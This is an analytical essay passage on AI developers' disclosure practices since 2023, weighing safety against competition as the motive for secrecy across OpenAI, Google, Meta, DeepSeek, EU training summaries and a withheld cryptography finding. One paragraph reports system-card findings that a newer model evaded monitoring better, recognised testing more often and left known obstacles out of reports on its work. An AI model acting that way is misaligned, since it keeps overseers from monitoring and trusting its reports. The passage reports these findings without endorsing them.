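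## What developers have disclosed since 2023, and what it says about the argument

Disclosures since 2023 provide a test of Falcon's prediction that other companies would copy OpenAI's secrecy, and of Kilcher's argument that safety served as cover for commercial secrecy. If fear of harm drives secrecy, developers should say least about the most dangerous information and share the rest more freely. If competition drives it, they should be secretive when they have a lead to protect, and open when they are behind or when openness helps them sell something. The strongest models tend to be both the most dangerous and the most valuable, so much of the record fits either explanation. The informative cases involve models or information that are dangerous or commercially valuable, but not both.

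### 2023 and 2024

Google began restricting its research publications before the GPT-4 report came out. Tiku and De Vynck reported in The Washington Post in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told his staff in February to hold back research papers until the company had turned the work into products. This rule was commercial, since releasing a product doesn't make a paper less dangerous. In 2022 Google had disclosed that the first PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but the *PaLM 2 Technical Report*, published in May 2023, withheld the new model's size and architecture. It stated only that the largest version was significantly smaller than its predecessor and used more training compute. This evidence supports competition as the motive for secrecy, though the February date means that Google was reacting to ChatGPT, not copying the GPT-4 report.

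In July 2023 Patel and Wong of the research firm SemiAnalysis published what they said was GPT-4's design. They put it at about 1.8 trillion parameters, divided among 16 "experts", parts of the network of which only a few work on any given token. About 280 billion parameters were active at a time, and the training data came to about 13 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training compute, applied to the active parameters, gives

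6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

or about 70 times as much as GPT-3. OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. Patel and Wong argued that OpenAI had kept the design quiet because others could replicate it, and not because it endangered humanity. No known misuse followed from the leak, which is mild evidence that the details were not dangerous. But anyone who wanted to act on them needed tens of millions of dollars and thousands of chips, so a quiet aftermath is what one would expect on either reading.

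Meta voluntarily published the same kind of information a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, using up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It gives the rough mix of the data (half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% languages other than English) and reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of the training run. It does not list the websites the text came from.

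If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are roughly right, Meta used more compute than OpenAI had, and still saw no danger in publishing the numbers. In a letter accompanying the release, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the difference by saying that selling access to models was not Meta's business. This is good evidence that competition explains OpenAI's secrecy. A defender of OpenAI could answer that Meta was more reckless, but that answer is weaker because OpenAI has never explained how disclosing a parameter count could cause harm.

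### DeepSeek and OpenAI's return to open weights

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" among other factors. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it.

The method in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025) is simple enough to state in a few lines. The model writes a group of answers to a question that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem. Each answer i gets a reward rᵢ, mostly for being correct, and the training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with a high relative score

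Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

This technique alone raised the share of problems that an early version solved on a difficult American mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed, the kind of information that one LessWrong commenter had thought most useful to a new competitor. It did not release its training data, and within days Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct the missing parts. When the paper appeared in Nature that September, after peer review, DeepSeek had added more on safety and reported that the R1 stage of training cost $294,000.

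DeepSeek was a challenger with little to lose abroad and a reputation to gain, so its openness fits the competition reading. It is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, though, because DeepSeek may have worried less about misuse. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence. In February 2025, about two weeks after R1 came out, OpenAI began showing users a more detailed version of its own models' reasoning. Doing so had not become any safer, but OpenAI now had a rival that showed its model's reasoning for free.

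On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights and publishing more research. Altman replied that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and it was not the top priority. In the same session, he said he expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in earlier years. He did not say that open models had turned out to be safer than OpenAI had thought, and the timing suggests that competition was behind his change of view.

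In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that anyone could use commercially. The model card gave the larger model's size (117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token), its 36 layers and its training time of 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. OpenAI could hardly have withheld most of the architecture, since anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. It disclosed less where it had a choice. It described the dataset as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge, named no sources, and only outlined the later training stages.

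OpenAI based its decision to release the weights partly on measurements of how dangerous the model could be. Altman had postponed the launch for more safety tests, and OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could do with it. They concluded that even this version did not reach the company's "High" risk level. OpenAI's silence about the training data is much harder to explain by safety, because a malicious user who already has the whole model gains almost nothing from a list of its broad sources.

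### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure disclosure across the industry. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's flagship model, with one point for each item the company has made public. The first edition had 32 questions on what goes into a model (data, labour, compute), 33 on the model itself (size, abilities, risks) and 35 on its distribution and use. The researchers searched for the information themselves for that edition, but in 2024 they asked the companies to submit it.

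| Edition | Companies | Average | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 48 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 49 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 35 | 95 (IBM) |

OpenAI ranked third in 2023, with GPT-4 as its flagship, because many of the questions concern usage policies and risks, which it did document. In the 2025 edition, its score fell from 49 to 35, partly because the researchers had rewritten many of the questions and made the test harder, but its rank also fell, to seventh.

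IBM's score of 95 fits the view that competition determines what companies disclose, but in a way Kilcher did not mention. IBM's corporate customers want to know what is in a model before they build on it, so disclosure helps IBM compete. Meta fell from first place to a score of 31, having released Llama 4 without a technical report like the one for Llama 3. Llama 4 disappointed many users, so danger seems an unlikely reason for Meta to disclose less. Still, the index can't show whether the leading laboratories withhold information for safety or for competitive advantage, because their models are both the riskiest and the most profitable.

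### OpenAI's newest models

By late 2026 OpenAI had a much stronger safety argument for secrecy than in 2023, because the danger Sutskever predicted that year had partly arrived. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

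The card's section on data and training is three short paragraphs long. OpenAI wrote that it had trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It gave no model size, training compute or data sources. The equivalent sentence in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, had at least distinguished between public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has dozens of test results and a price list but no parameter count or training compute either.

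The one exception was hardware, which was on the 2023 list of withheld items. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Nobody can calculate the compute from the number of chips without knowing how long the training run lasted, so rivals learn little from the figure, but it does show investors and customers that OpenAI has a very large data centre. OpenAI seems to have disclosed it for commercial reasons.

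A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on data and training, followed by many more on dangerous abilities and safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for what was new and important, and went straight from the safety overview to OpenAI's internal use of the models. He found plenty about risk, including OpenAI's reports that the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

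These admissions count against the cynical view that OpenAI talks about safety only to look responsible, because they are embarrassing and some give customers a reason to hesitate. But OpenAI's silence about size and compute supports that view. OpenAI withheld those figures when its chief scientist thought its models were not very dangerous, and it still withholds them for a model it rates as critical. If danger were the reason, we would expect the policy to have changed as the danger grew, though it could hardly have become much stricter, since OpenAI was already withholding nearly everything.

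OpenAI now also makes a safety argument for hiding its models' exact reasoning. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, and the written reasoning is especially useful for this. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, treats the protection of reasoning traces as a matter of cybersecurity and national security. The danger is real if someone can copy Astra's hacking skills without its safeguards. But in 2024 OpenAI defended hiding the reasoning partly as a competitive advantage, and it would also lose customers to a copied model, so this case favours neither the safety explanation nor the commercial one.

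### What European law has added

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Developers must give broad ranges for how much text, image, audio and video data they used, and name the large public datasets. They must also describe their licensed, purchased, crawled, user-generated and synthetic data, and explain how they respect copyright opt-outs. For crawled data, large companies are supposed to list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The template does not cover parameter counts or training compute.

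The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The office can now fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

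OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. The summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July. The information did not become less dangerous that week, so danger can't have been the reason for the delay. The delay also doesn't show that rivals would have gained much from the information, since OpenAI may just have put off the paperwork until there was a penalty for not publishing it.

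OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI crawled the web itself, used conversations from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex subject to users' settings, and generated synthetic data with models including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. This is far more detail than the GPT-4 report gave. But the only dataset OpenAI named is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It listed categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of domain names. Asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rights holders, it ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no". It also did not disclose what share of the data came from each source, though it had voluntarily published such shares for GPT-3 in 2020.

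The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of the other big laboratories do about as badly. Meta's recent Muse models get a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 gets a D+ for both, despite DeepSeek's openness about methods. The top grades go to open projects such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The lab found no summary for gpt-oss, a year after OpenAI released the weights. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small open-weight model, gets a D and an F. Safety can hardly explain the missing information for models that anyone can download. Competition isn't a very convincing explanation for Phi-4 either, and copyright worries or neglect seem more likely.

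### Secrecy about a specific hazard

A case from December 2026 looks very different. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two major rivals, announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines".

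The companies did disclose what people need to protect themselves. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to switch to those standards and promised to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. They also told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. So someone outside the companies knows what they are withholding, and the main reason for withholding it will weaken as vulnerable systems are replaced. OpenAI named neither a specific harm nor a date in the GPT-4 report.

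Anthropic's earlier behaviour makes the safety explanation more convincing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, the company also published findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum cryptography. According to Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. Within five months, Anthropic published the results that endangered nobody and withheld those that might. The commercial value of the findings can't easily explain that difference. This is the clearest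 case in the record for the safety explanation, although the July and November publications are evidence about Anthropic, not OpenAI.

Commercial motives may also have played some part. The methods might help a rival laboratory as well as an attacker, and the announcement advertises how capable the unreleased models are. The companies did not explain why they withheld the discovery timelines.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to assess it and respond. She objects to slowing the research itself. Much of cryptography's strength comes from decades of open scrutiny, she argues, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She has a commercial interest as a co-founder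 of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, secrecy helps only if people use the extra time to replace the vulnerable systems.
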